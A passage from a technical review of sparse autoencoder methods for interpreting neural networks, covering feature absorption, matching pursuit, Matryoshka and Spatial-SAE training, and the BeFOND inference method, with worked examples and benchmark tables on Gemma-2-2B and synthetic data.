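The numbers fit a merged atom that adds about 0.78 of the parent whenever the child is present. The parent's own latent supplies the rest, and is inactive if the parent's strength is below 0.78. Partial absorption still occurred with a looser association, where 5% of the child's appearances were without the parent. The parent's latent then had a coefficient of only 0.67 on inputs with both.

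### The same merged atom under different rules

We can see what the decoding rule contributes in an example where the parent feature is p = (1, 0), the child feature is c = (0, 1), and the activation x = (1, 1) contains both. We assume training has already produced the atoms p and m = (1, 1)/√2, so the child's atom has absorbed the parent. The inner products of x with p and m are 1 and 1.41.

| Rule | Coefficient of p | Coefficient of m | Reconstruction |
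|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | 0 | 1.41 | (1, 1) |
| TopK with tied weights, k = 2 | 1 | 1.41 | (2, 1) |
| One-pass rule with separate weights | 0 | 1.41 | (1, 1) |

Matching pursuit selects m first, which leaves a residual of zero, so p stays inactive even though the parent is present. TopK with tied weights activates both latents and so includes the parent twice in the reconstruction. To avoid this, a one-pass rule has to learn separate encoder vectors, such as (1, −1) for p and (0, 1.41) for m. The −1, which matching pursuit doesn't need to learn, is the negative weight that appears in Chanin and colleagues' proof and in their trained autoencoders.

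A rule that uses the residual may therefore make absorption easier. The example only illustrates how this could happen, and doesn't show that matching pursuit causes more absorption in practice. One-pass autoencoders evidently learn the negative weight without much difficulty.

However, matching pursuit also reconstructs x exactly in two steps from the correct atoms, p and c. The merged atom lowers the error only if there are too few steps for all the features present. An MP-SAE that stops at a residual threshold has no loss term that rewards using fewer steps. In the tree experiment, the MP-SAE used this stopping rule and kept parent and child features separate.

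Second, matching pursuit is less accurate with the merged atom when the features vary in strength. If x = (1, 0.5), it selects m with a coefficient of 1.06, which overestimates the child, and then p with 0.25. This leaves a squared error of 0.06, which the signed rule can't reduce. The separate encoder vectors reconstruct x exactly whenever the parent is at least as strong as the child. Here they give p a coefficient of 0.5 and m one of 0.71. So when strengths vary, a merged dictionary can increase the error of matching pursuit more than that of a one-pass rule. This example doesn't show which effect is larger in a trained autoencoder.

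### How SAEBench scores absorption

The usual test, which Chanin and colleagues devised, relies on spelling because the correct answers are known. For each letter, they train a logistic regression classifier on the language model's activations to detect tokens that start with it. Sparse probing then identifies the main latents for the letter. It adds a second latent only if this raises the classifier's F1 by more than 0.03, so a split into capital and lowercase letters doesn't count as absorption. A token counts as absorbed if it meets four conditions:

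- The classifier on the activations recognises the letter.
- None of the main latents is active.
- Setting one other latent to zero reduces the model's preference for the correct letter by at least 1.0 more than doing the same to any other latent.
- That latent's cosine similarity with the classifier's direction is above 0.025.

The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number the classifier identifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds from Gemma Scope and some L1 and TopK ones they trained themselves. Wider and sparser autoencoders absorbed more. They consider the score an underestimate, because it misses main latents that are only weakly active and features that several latents absorb together. The score also fails after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied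 the spelling information to a later token, and changing the original token no longer affects the answer.

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues use a more flexible version that works in every layer and covers both of the missed cases. It measures how much of the letter's direction each latent supplies. If d is the classifier's direction, Chanin and colleagues write latent i's share as

zᵢ⟨Dᵢ, d⟩ / ⟨x, d⟩.

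The test looks for tokens where the main latents supply too little and other latents make up the difference. In the example above, d is (1, 0). Under matching pursuit, p supplies none of the parent's direction and m supplies all of it, so the input counts as absorbed. In an example from *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026), other latents take over on three of ten tokens that start with S, so the final score is 30%. According to *Feature Hedging* (2025), SAEBench also reports a separate "absorption fraction" for cases where the parent's latent is active but weaker than it should be.

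The score depends on the codes as well as the atoms. TopK with tied weights activates p in the example, so the test would detect no absorption, although m still contains the parent and the reconstruction is wrong. The score also does not count false positives. A main latent that is active on too many tokens will rarely be inactive where the test could detect absorption, and Chanin and colleagues found that latents become less precise as L0 rises. Absorption scores are therefore comparable only at a similar L0 and should be read alongside precision. They also cover only first-letter features, so they may not show how often an autoencoder absorbs semantic features.

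### Matryoshka training

Bussmann and colleagues reduce absorption by changing what the autoencoder must reconstruct. They order the latents and choose several sizes m₁ < m₂ < … up to the full dictionary. The first m₁ latents must reconstruct the activation by themselves, as must the first m₂, and so on. The loss is

Σ ‖x − b − D₁:ₘ z₁:ₘ‖², summed over the chosen sizes m,

plus the usual auxiliary term for dead latents. D₁:ₘ and z₁:ₘ are the first m atoms and their coefficients. The name comes from Russian nesting dolls.

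Suppose the parent's latent belongs to the smallest group and the child's latent only to the full dictionary. On the input p + c, separate latents give a squared error of 1 in the small group, which lacks the child, and none in the full dictionary. If the child's latent absorbs the parent, the full dictionary is still exact, but the small group reconstructs nothing and has an error of 2. Absorption therefore raises the total loss from 1 to 2. This penalty on absorption applies only when the latents are in different groups. If both belong to the smallest group, every reconstruction includes both, and merging them saves an active latent as before.

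The small group's loss can also distort its atoms. If the group has a single latent and the child accompanies the parent 20% of the time, the direction that minimises the group's error lies about 13° from p, towards c, because tilting towards c captures part of the child feature, which has no latent in the group. The full dictionary's loss pulls the atom back, but not all the way to p. A small group may therefore learn a parent latent that includes a little of its common children.

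The effect on absorption in language models is large. Bussmann and colleagues trained autoencoders with 65,536 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using five nested sizes starting at 2,048. The table compares these autoencoders with ordinary BatchTopK autoencoders at an L0 of 40.

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka with BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption score | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
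| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka and BatchTopK autoencoders use the same decoding rule, hyperparameters and data, in the same order. The nested loss alone cut absorption by about 90%, but it also reduced explained variance by two percentage points and lengthened training by roughly 50%. At larger L0 values, replacing activations with Matryoshka reconstructions harmed the language model's predictions about as little as using BatchTopK reconstructions. Some of the variance that Matryoshka loses may therefore have little effect on those predictions.

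An example beyond spelling comes from autoencoders trained on a model of children's stories. In one with 300 latents, a single latent was active on "she", "girl" and female names. In one with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent was not active on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka autoencoder with 25,000 latents had latents for individual names and also a general one without such gaps.

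*Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) uses the name Matryoshka for a different method. It nests values of k instead of parts of the dictionary, training one autoencoder to reconstruct each activation from its few highest-scoring latents and also from many more. On CLIP embeddings, this gave sparser codes than ReLU and better reconstruction than TopK. But it doesn't reserve any latents for general features. By the counting argument, the reconstructions with a small k should even encourage merging, because one merged latent can replace two separate ones.

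### Gaps in visual concepts

Autoencoders for image models produce a different kind of gap, where a latent for grass, for example, may be active on scattered parts of a lawn while other latents cover the rest. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* attributes this partly to how the training loss treats the patches that an image model divides a picture into.

Minimising squared error plus a penalty R(z) is equivalent to finding the most probable code if the noise is Gaussian and codes have a prior probability proportional to exp(−λR(z)). A standard autoencoder sums the penalty over patches, so the prior is a product over patches and treats their codes as independent. As a result, shuffling the patches together with their codes doesn't change the loss, and a latent that covers a continuous region has no advantage over one that covers the same number of scattered patches.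 This independence is between patches, not between features within a patch, so it doesn't cause the absorption in the examples above.

Real activations violate the independence assumption. In DINOv2, a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than the same number of randomly chosen patches from the same image do. Assuming independence doesn't create fragments by itself, but it means the loss doesn't penalize them. The paper also identifies a second cause, which is that at a fixed L0, the dictionary that reconstructs best may have atoms that mix several concepts.

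The proposed remedy, Spatial-SAE, splits each patch's code into a smooth part and a local part. It computes the smooth part from the neighbouring patches alone and subtracts its reconstruction. A second encoder then computes the local part from the residual. The loss penalises smooth codes that differ between neighbouring patches and local codes that vary too little from patch to patch. Spatial-SAE therefore changes both the decoding rule and the objective. Its subtraction step resembles matching pursuit, but Spatial-SAE can activate many latents in each of its two steps.

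The paper first tests the method on synthetic 16 × 16 grids with known features, using 300 settings for each sparsity rule. The table shows how often Spatial-SAE beat the matching standard autoencoder.

| Sparsity rule | MCC | F1 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 85.0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

With three of the four rules, Spatial-SAE recovered the features better in most or all settings but reconstructed the activations worse in every setting. The synthetic features consist of a smooth part and a local part, which favours the method, although the data don't follow its prior exactly. In a control that used the two-part encoder with and without the spatial penalties, adding the penalties raised F1 in every setting, by up to 6.9 percentage points.

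For DINOv2 activations, the paper uses photographs in which people outlined and labelled the objects and regions. For each class, it divides the F1 of the latent that best detects the class by the F1 of a linear classifier. With TopK, Spatial-SAE raised this score from 57.5% to 65.4%. A measure of how similar the codes are within a region also rose, from 15.5 to 25.9, but the training loss directly encourages such similarity, so the F1 result is better evidence. A language model that wasn't told which method produced each latent also rated Spatial-SAE's latents as more consistent.

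The drop in reconstruction quality, which the paper calls modest, is much larger than Matryoshka's two points. The standard autoencoder's R² was higher by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the image and by 0.37 for those that change quickly. The paper argues that few concepts depend on the fast-changing patterns, which may be true of lawns and ceilings but is less likely for small objects and edges. The experiments don't include matching pursuit. An MP-SAE also encodes each patch separately, so its loss doesn't favor continuous regions any more than a one-pass autoencoder's does.

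## Does matching pursuit give more useful features than TopK in language models?

Matching pursuit did not give more useful features in the most direct test so far. In December 2025, Chanin trained MP-SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and compared them with one-pass autoencoders of the same size. The MP-SAEs reconstructed activations better, but their latents were worse at detecting labelled properties and showed more absorption. Chanin cautions that he trained only a few MP-SAEs and that the analysis is not rigorous.

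### Seven autoencoders for one layer

All the autoencoders had about 32,000 latents and learned from layer 12 activations on 300 million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection. Chanin trained three MP-SAEs:

- One stopped when the residual was shorter than 50, or after 300 steps. Its average L0 was about 85.
- One stopped at a residual length of 30, or after 400 steps, which gave an L0 of about 265.
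- A "static" version took exactly 85 steps on every activation.

The first two could also stop early if they started selecting the same latent repeatedly. For comparison, Chanin trained a BatchTopK autoencoder and a Matryoshka version of BatchTopK at each L0, with the same data and hardware. He released all seven autoencoders under the username chanind, in *SAEs for use with the SAELens library*.

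The ranking was the same at both L0 values:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka | MP-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | middle | lowest | highest |
| Sparse probing, 1 and 16 latents | better than MP-SAE | better than MP-SAE | lowest |
| Absorption | middle | lowest | highest |

The probing tests covered more than 140 datasets, and Chanin describes the MP-SAEs' deficit as notable. He was particularly keen to see the absorption scores because *From Flat to Hierarchical* presents matching pursuit as a way to handle hierarchies, but the MP-SAEs did much worse than ordinary BatchTopK. The absorption test did give the expected result for Matryoshka SAEs, which are known to reduce absorption. They had the least absorption, even though Karvonen and colleagues had found that their advantages were clearest with 65,000 latents and might disappear in smaller dictionaries.

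Chanin also tried to run the SCR and TPP tests, but they encode activations so often that they took too long with matching pursuit. The missing results matter little, since his later audit found both tests unreliable.

Each setting was trained only once, so chance could have affected the ranking. If chance alone determined the probing scores, both MP-SAEs would rank below both one-pass autoencoders at an L0 of 85 one time in six, and the single MP-SAE would come last at an L0 of 265 one time in three. The two results would occur together about one time in 18.

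Vafaii and colleagues measured how much single-latent probing accuracy varied between training seeds at the same layer, using 524,000 latents. The standard deviation was 0.002 for Matryoshka and 0.007 for an iterative method that also solves for each input's code. If MP-SAEs vary by a similar amount, differences between seeds would be unlikely to explain a gap of several hundredths.

### Training time

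A standard autoencoder took about 2 hours to train on one Nvidia H100 GPU, and an MP-SAE took about 24 hours. Without a residual threshold and a cap on the number of steps, training could easily take more than 100 hours. Each step requires about 75 million multiplications for a dictionary of this size.

The static version trained more than three times as fast as the version with a threshold of 50, although both had an L0 of about 85. This is probably because a batch isn't finished until its slowest activation is. If nearly every batch contained an activation that needed all 300 steps, the threshold version would take about 3.5 times as many steps per batch (300/85), which is close to the measured difference.

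The static version also reconstructed activations slightly better than the version that varied the number of steps. A residual threshold gives extra steps to activations with large residuals, even when each step removes very little error. To minimise the total error, the extra steps would have to go to the activations where they reduce it most. Chanin sees no disadvantage to the static version and recommends it.

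These training times limit how much data an MP-SAE can learn from. Chanin notes that researchers often train autoencoders on more than a billion tokens. At 24 hours per 300 million tokens, one billion would take 80 hours, and the 8 billion used for the larger Gemma Scope dictionaries would take almost four weeks. The comparison used the same number of tokens for every method, so the MP-SAEs had about 12 times as much training time, yet they did worse on probing and absorption. With equal training time, the one-pass autoencoders could have trained on far more data.

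### No dead latents

None of the MP-SAEs had dead latents, which surprised Chanin because he used no auxiliary loss to prevent them. In the image experiments in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, by contrast, the training procedure slightly raised the score of any latent that was inactive throughout a batch.

Tied weights may explain why the latents stayed in use. In an ordinary TopK autoencoder, a latent's encoder vector can drift away from its atom, or its bias can fall too low for the latent to reach the top k. An MP-SAE has no encoder vectors or biases for individual latents. Each step also subtracts a strong feature, which gives an unused atom another chance to match what remains. Chanin doesn't know whether dead latents would appear in much wider dictionaries, such as those with over 100,000 latents.

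A dictionary without dead latents can reconstruct activations better because it has more atoms to choose from. But the probing scores suggest that many of the extra atoms didn't correspond to recognisable properties.

### Atoms shorter than 1

Like the original MP-SAE code, Chanin's code set every atom's length to 1 at the start of training but didn't keep it fixed. The atoms became shorter in the autoencoders with an L0 of 85, so each residual was only approximately orthogonal to the atom just subtracted.

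Chanin asks whether the shorter atoms are a degenerate way to improve reconstruction or a sensible way to reduce interference from overlapping features. They could reduce interference in cases like the following. Suppose u₁ and u₂ are unit vectors with an inner product of 0.5, and x = 2u₁ + u₂. With atoms of length 1, matching pursuit first subtracts 2.5u₁, because the first atom's score includes part of the second feature. It then subtracts 0.75u₂, leaving a squared error of 0.19.

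Shortening the first atom to length √0.8, or about 0.89, corrects for the overlap. The algorithm still selects that atom first, but subtracts only 2u₁, since 0.8 × 2.5 = 2. The residual is exactly u₂, so the second step leaves no error.

The correction is wrong for other inputs because an atom has the same length on every input where it is active. If x = 2u₁, the short atom removes only 1.6u₁, and the algorithm has to select it again to recover more of the rest. In versions that stop when a selection is repeated, this may end encoding early.

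Shortening an atom can't reduce the error at the final step, because subtracting the full projection always leaves the least error. It helps only if later steps can use the part of the projection that remains. An autoencoder with a low L0 has fewer steps in which to correct an early overestimate, which may be why the atoms shrank at an L0 of 85. Training the same MP-SAE with atoms fixed at length 1 would show whether the shrinkage contributes to the poor probing and absorption scores.

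### What the original paper tested on language

*From Flat to Hierarchical* tests a language model only in an appendix, which gives a preliminary comparison of MP-SAE with ReLU and TopK autoencoders on a four-layer transformer trained on simple children's stories. The main experiments used vision and vision-language models because purely linguistic representations can change considerably with context.

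The autoencoders used activations from the middle of the transformer, with four times as many latents as activation dimensions and an L0 of 100. They were trained on about 40,000 batches of 5,000 tokens, or 200 million tokens. That is two thirds of the amount in Chanin's experiment, which also used a much larger model and a much wider range of text.

The appendix's finding that MP-SAE's error keeps falling as more latents become available is compatible with Chanin's results, because the appendix doesn't test probing, absorption or interventions on the model. The paper also doesn't claim that MP-SAE is a "superior" architecture.

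### Other iterative rules on language models

Chanin's result is one of several in which a more exact decoding rule improved reconstruction but not the features. By contrast, Sun, Wang and Hu (2026) argue in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders* that amortised inference is responsible for a trade-off between absorption, splitting, dead latents and latents that are active too often. Increasing sparsity usually made several of these problems worse. They report that the problems became significantly milder when they relied less on a shared encoder.

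They tried two alternatives. Semi-amortised inference starts with the encoder's code and refines it for each input, while non-amortised inference solves for the code without an encoder. Because solving for every input is slow, they also proposed LocA-SAE, which groups latents that point in similar directions and uses an encoder for each group. This keeps most of the speed of a one-pass rule.

The detailed results are less uniform than this summary suggests. According to Vafaii and colleagues, who review the study in an appendix:

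- Refining the codes with ISTA improved reconstruction, but hardly changed the probing scores of BatchTopK autoencoders.
- Solving for the codes with ISTA alone increased splitting in TopK autoencoders for Gemma.
- The same change increased the number of dead latents in standard autoencoders for Pythia, a family of small open language models.
- LocA-SAE eliminated dead latents on Gemma, but scored below a standard autoencoder on probing.

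These results contrast with the gains in probe selectivity and interventions on Pythia-160M. Vafaii and colleagues conclude that the practical benefit of iterative refinement depends on the task. Their group includes Chanin and Fel, a co-author of the MP-SAE papers, so researchers from both sides of the comparison support this conclusion.

Chanin's absorption result is hard to reconcile with the claim that amortised inference causes absorption. An MP-SAE has no learned encoder apart from the dictionary, but it showed more absorption than the one-pass autoencoders. Absorption also reduces the number of active latents however the codes are computed, so even a perfect solver could get sparser codes by using merged atoms. Sun and colleagues may be right that poor encoders make absorption worse in some autoencoders, but absorption evidently persists without a separate encoder.

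### Why the result differs from the tree experiment

In the tree experiment, MP-SAE was the only method that recovered both the separation between levels and the overlap within them, but on Gemma it had the most absorption. *SynthSAEBench* is consistent with the Gemma result, since MP-SAE recovered the features poorly there despite having the best reconstruction. The small tree is therefore the exception, and its data differ from Gemma's in several ways.

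One difference is geometry. In the tree, parents and children were exactly orthogonal, while in a language model they may overlap. But moderate overlap shouldn't cause much trouble if the dictionary is correct. Suppose a word's activation contains a letter feature of strength s and a stronger feature for the word itself, and their atoms have an inner product of ρ. After matching pursuit subtracts the word's atom, the score of the letter's atom is

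s(1 − ρ²),

however strong the word feature is. With an overlap of 0.12, similar to that between the "short" latent and the letter S in Gemma Scope, the letter keeps 98.6% of its strength. Overlap of this size can't by itself explain why the letter's latent is inactive. The more likely cause is that training has built the letter into the atoms for individual words.

The number of steps could explain why this happened on Gemma and not in the tree. Merged atoms help matching pursuit mainly when it has too few steps for all the active features. It had enough steps in the tree, but on Gemma it stopped with much more of the activation unexplained. There, an atom that combined a word with its first letter could free a step for another feature.

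Chanin similarly regards absorption as a degenerate way to improve reconstruction at a given L0, and suggests that a more expressive rule may be better at exploiting it. The ranking fits this view, because the method with the best reconstruction had the most absorption and the one with the worst had the least. But Matryoshka was designed to reduce absorption while accepting somewhat worse reconstruction, so its place in the ranking is weak evidence about matching pursuit. MP-SAE's better reconstruction could also come from more accurate coefficients or accidental matches between atoms and the residual.

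The absorption test may also put matching pursuit at a disadvantage. An MP-SAE latent's coefficient depends on which atoms the algorithm has already subtracted, so the same feature may produce a large coefficient on one input and none on another. The test starts by choosing the latents that best predict a letter, and a letter latent that varies in this way could look absorbed even if its atom is correct. However, Chanin couldn't think of a reason the test would be invalid for MP-SAEs. A flaw in the test also wouldn't explain the probing results, which cover many properties other than spelling. Unexplained gaps in when a latent fires also make it less useful as a detector, whatever causes them.

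### An experiment that would separate the explanations

Researchers could use Chanin's released dictionaries to test whether the problem comes from the atoms or the codes. They would freeze the BatchTopK and MP-SAE dictionaries, decode each with both matching pursuit and a newly trained one-pass encoder, and repeat the absorption and probing tests at the same L0. The explanations predict different results:

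| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Training merged the atoms | The MP-SAE dictionary scores badly under both rules |
| The test penalises matching pursuit's codes | Both dictionaries score badly under matching pursuit |
| Chance in training | The ranking changes when the dictionaries are retrained with new seeds |

The test of merged atoms should also include a measurement that doesn't use codes, such as the overlap between the atoms for individual words and a letter's direction. If matching pursuit caused absorption by merging atoms, this overlap should be greater in the MP-SAE dictionary than in the BatchTopK one.

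The two published accounts of the earlier swap experiments on synthetic data suggest different outcomes. The preprint by Barin-Pacela and colleagues attributes the error to the dictionary, which suggests that changing the decoding rule would help little. The abstract in the conference proceedings instead describes the amortisation gap as the dominant source of error. The experiments did not test a one-pass encoder with a dictionary trained by matching pursuit, so neither account predicts how that combination would perform.

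Testing the role of geometry requires data with known features. Researchers could modify the tree in two separate tests. The first would add overlap between levels while allowing enough steps for every active concept, and the second would keep the levels orthogonal but allow fewer steps than there are active concepts. If absorption appears only in the first test, geometry is responsible. If it appears only in the second, too few steps are the cause, and an MP-SAE on Gemma should absorb less when it can take more. Chanin's autoencoders at L0 values of 85 and 265 offer a first comparison. Because the absorption scores of one-pass autoencoders also change with L0, the comparison should measure whether matching pursuit's disadvantage shrinks at the higher L0.

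## What changes when all features compete to explain an input?

In an MP-SAE, an atom already in the code can lower the scores of later candidates, but a later atom can't lower the coefficient of an earlier one. BeFOND, an iterative method that Vafaii and colleagues published in October 2026, lets every latent affect every other. BeFOND also changes how the dictionary is trained, so its results don't depend on the decoding rule alone.

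### Explaining away

Rain or a sprinkler can make grass wet. If the roof is wet too, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely, even though a wet roof is no direct evidence about the sprinkler. Evidence for one cause lowers the probability of another cause that could explain the same observation, an effect called explaining away.

Vafaii and colleagues turn this into an activation with two entries, the wetness of the lawn and of the roof. Rain has the atom (2, 3) and the sprinkler (2, 0). Each cause has a prior probability of 10%, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1.05. If the activation is (2, 1.5), the roof entry is halfway between dry and wet, and each cause has a probability of 29%. If the activation is (2, 3), the probability of rain rises to 96% and that of the sprinkler falls to 3%.

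The sprinkler atom has no roof component, so its inner product with the activation is the same in both cases. TopK with tied weights compares this score with the rain latent's score only to rank the two latents. With k = 1, it drops the sprinkler. With k = 2 and atoms rescaled to length 1, it keeps both latents at their full scores when the roof is wet, so it reconstructs a lawn wetness of 4 instead of 2.

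Matching pursuit decodes the wet roof correctly because subtracting rain leaves no residual. On the ambiguous roof, rain scores 2.36 and the sprinkler scores 2, so matching pursuit selects rain first, with a coefficient of 2.36, and then gives the sprinkler only 0.69, even though the two causes were equally likely.

### How BeFOND computes a code

BeFOND treats each latent as either on or off, so the length of an atom has to represent the usual strength of its feature. For each latent it computes a probability rᵢ that the latent is on. It adjusts these probabilities to lower a quantity called the free energy,

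F = (average of ‖x − b − Dz‖²) / (2σ²) + β Σ KL(rᵢ, πᵢ).

The average is over on/off codes z drawn with probabilities r, and σ² is the noise variance, assumed equal in every dimension. KL measures how far rᵢ is from a reference probability πᵢ. The references start out small, so a latent needs evidence to turn on.

To lower F, BeFOND computes the support for each latent:

aᵢ = (⟨Dᵢ, x − b⟩ − ½‖Dᵢ‖² − Σ ⟨Dᵢ, Dⱼ⟩ rⱼ) / σ², summed over all j ≠ i.

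The inner product with x − b is the score that a one-pass rule with tied weights would use, and ½‖Dᵢ‖² acts as a threshold. The sum makes the latents compete, because a latent that is probably on reduces the support for every latent whose atom overlaps positively with its own and increases it for those with a negative overlap. In effect, BeFOND compares atom i with what is left of the activation after subtracting all the other latents, each weighted by its probability. Matching pursuit also compares atoms with a residual, but it subtracts only the atoms it has already selected.

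In the simplest version, the new log-odds of latent i, ln(rᵢ/(1 − rᵢ)), equal the log-odds of πᵢ plus aᵢ/β. With β = 1 and the prior of 0.1 as a fixed reference, the wet roof gives these probabilities:

| Updates | Rain | Sprinkler |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

The sprinkler's probability rises at first because the probability of rain is still low, then falls once the probability of rain is high. Without the competition, the sprinkler's probability would settle at 0.41.

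On the ambiguous roof, both causes settle at 0.23, below the exact 0.29. In the exact solution, rain and the sprinkler are very unlikely to be on together. BeFOND can't represent that dependence, because it stores a separate probability for each latent.

In their experiments, Vafaii and colleagues use a version that replaces the reference after each step with the probabilities just computed, so the original prior counts once while the evidence counts again at every step. On the ambiguous roof, both probabilities would drift to 0.5, and on the wet roof they would approach 1 and 0. They acknowledge that this isn't ordinary Bayesian updating, because looking at the same input again provides no new information. It does push the probabilities of most latents towards 0 or 1, and BeFOND counts a latent as active if its probability exceeds 0.5.

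### Why one projection can't give exact probabilities

A one-pass rule with separate encoder weights can imitate some of this. An encoder vector in the direction (3, −2) is perpendicular to the rain atom, so it removes all cross-talk from rain into the sprinkler latent. Such weights gave exact codes in the earlier noise-free examples whenever the atoms were linearly independent, but they no longer give the right probabilities when there is noise.

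Vafaii and colleagues prove this for latents that are independently on or off, with prior probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 and Gaussian noise. If atom i is neither orthogonal nor parallel to some other atom, no encoder vector w, bias c and function f satisfy

f(⟨w, x⟩ + c) = probability that latent i is on, given x,

for every x. With two positively overlapping atoms and a noise variance of 1, the log-odds of latent 1 rise fastest in the direction

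D₁ − h(x)D₂,

where h(x) is a positive number that depends on the activation. It is large when x leaves latent 2 in doubt, and close to zero when latent 2 is clearly on or clearly off. The direction therefore changes with x, whereas a function of ⟨w, x⟩ can only change along w. In the example, the roof matters for the sprinkler only while there is doubt about rain.

The best single-projection encoder has to compromise between tied weights and complete removal of cross-talk. When Vafaii and colleagues fitted one numerically, its direction for the sprinkler was 20° below the lawn axis. Tied weights would put it at 0°, and completely removing rain's cross-talk would put it at 34°. The encoder underestimated the sprinkler's probability on the ambiguous roof (0.14, compared with the exact value of 0.29) and overestimated it on the wet roof (0.06, compared with 0.03). Over all inputs, its average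 divergence from the exact probabilities was 0.0216 nats (a unit of information), compared with 0.0085 for BeFOND with a fixed reference.

O'Neill and colleagues' theorem requires more atoms than dimensions, but this proposition holds even for two atoms in a plane. The proposition covers ReLU, JumpReLU, gated autoencoders with shared weights, and BatchTopK with its fixed test-time threshold. It doesn't cover TopK, because whether a TopK latent is active depends on the scores of all the others. TopK is still not exact, as the reconstructed lawn wetness of 4 shows.

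The proposition concerns exact probabilities for every input, so an encoder can violate it and still make nearly all its on/off decisions correctly. Vafaii and colleagues also prove that BeFOND is more accurate on average than any single-projection encoder if the reference stays fixed, β is 1 and the atoms are short relative to the noise. This guarantee doesn't cover the main synthetic run, which used a moving reference and β = 1.6.

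### Making rare features learn as fast as common ones

An atom changes only on inputs where its latent is active, so atoms for rare features train slowly. If a feature is present in a fraction ρ of inputs, the average gradient for its atom is proportional to ρ. In *SynthSAEBench*, the most common features appear 800 times as often as the rarest.

BeFOND corrects for this by rescaling the dictionary update:

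change in D = η (average of (x − b)rᵀ − DQ) P⁻¹.

Each entry of Q is the average probability that two latents are both on, and P is the same matrix computed from the reference probabilities. For a single isolated latent, the bracket equals ρ times the atom's error, and multiplying by P⁻¹ cancels the ρ, so the atom approaches its best value at rate η, however rare the feature is. This rescaling is an example of a natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's probability distribution. BeFOND treats the probabilities r as fixed during the update, so unlike an MP-SAE, it doesn't have to backpropagate through the decoding steps.

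Vafaii and colleagues prove that the compensation is exact if the codes stay fixed and P equals Q. Under the same conditions, plain gradient descent would take at least 800 times as long in its slowest direction as in its fastest. Most autoencoders instead use Adam, an optimiser that already enlarges small gradients. In a simplified analysis of Adam, the lower bound on this ratio falls to the square root of 800, or about 28.

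Rescaling can't supply examples that are missing from the data. Each of the rarest features appears about once on average in a batch of 2,048 inputs and is absent from over a third of batches. Methods of this kind also can't separate two features that always occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no reconstruction objective can reliably do so without further assumptions.

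### Recovery as overlap rises

Vafaii and colleagues tested BeFOND on *SynthSAEBench* with 4,096 latents, again reducing the number of dimensions to increase the overlap between features. One of the baselines, mean-field with Adam, also solves iteratively for the probabilities of on/off latents but trains its dictionary with an ordinary optimiser. The table gives MCC, a measure of how well the atoms match the true directions, averaged over three seeds.

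| Method | 1,536 dimensions | 768 | 384 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Mean-field with Adam | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Matryoshka | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| BatchTopK | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

At 256 dimensions, BatchTopK's MCC fell to 0.49 and JumpReLU's to 0.56, while matching pursuit's stayed at 0.68. Vafaii and colleagues report that BeFOND had the highest MCC throughout. Overlap reduced the scores of matching pursuit and BeFOND the least, apart from a ReLU autoencoder that scored about 0.6 or below everywhere. Both methods subtract what other atoms already explain. However, Vafaii and colleagues also changed BeFOND's learning rate and β as the overlap rose, and nobody could choose these settings on a real model by checking feature recovery.

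An ablation measured the effect of competition directly by removing the interactions between latents and keeping the other settings the same. At 256 dimensions, the MCC was 0.281 without interactions and 0.686 when suppression between overlapping atoms was restored. When atoms could only increase one another's activations, nearly all 4,096 latents became active and the MCC was 0.283. The ablation used a single seed, and it probably exaggerates the benefit of competition over a good one-pass rule. JumpReLU also lacks these interactions, but it reached an MCC of 0.56 because its training suits a one-pass rule.

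### Detecting rare features

In a second test, the dictionary had 16,384 latents, one for each true feature. The table gives averages over three seeds. F1 is the average detection score over all features, and rare F1 is the same average over the least frequent quarter of them.

| Method | MCC | F1 | Rare F1 | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | under 1 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2 |
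| Mean-field with Adam | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 570 |
| ReLU with L1 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 149 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 5,159 |
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 8,092 |

BeFOND found almost all the rare features, but the ordinary one-pass baselines were weak, and about half of JumpReLU's latents were dead. Training recipes that revive or protect inactive latents greatly improved the one-pass methods. JumpReLU reached an MCC of 0.86, and Matryoshka reached a rare F1 of 0.85. BeFOND still led on all three scores, but it used 200 decoding steps per input in this test.

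Matching pursuit did much better here than in the earlier comparisons, where the dictionary had room for only a quarter of the features. It ranked second in the table on both MCC and rare F1. Greedy selection may make atoms drift towards mixtures mainly when many features have no atom of their own. If so, these results are weak evidence about language models, whose features probably outnumber the latents.

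### Results on Gemma-2-2B

For the test on a language model, Vafaii and colleagues trained dictionaries on 50 million tokens of activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. These are the results with 524,288 latents:

| Method | Probing accuracy, 1 latent | Probing accuracy, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.789 | 0.817 | 0.827 |
| Matryoshka | 0.774 | 0.813 | 0.743 |
| BatchTopK | 0.773 | 0.814 | 0.748 |
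| Mean-field with Adam | 0.751 | 0.786 | 0.685 |

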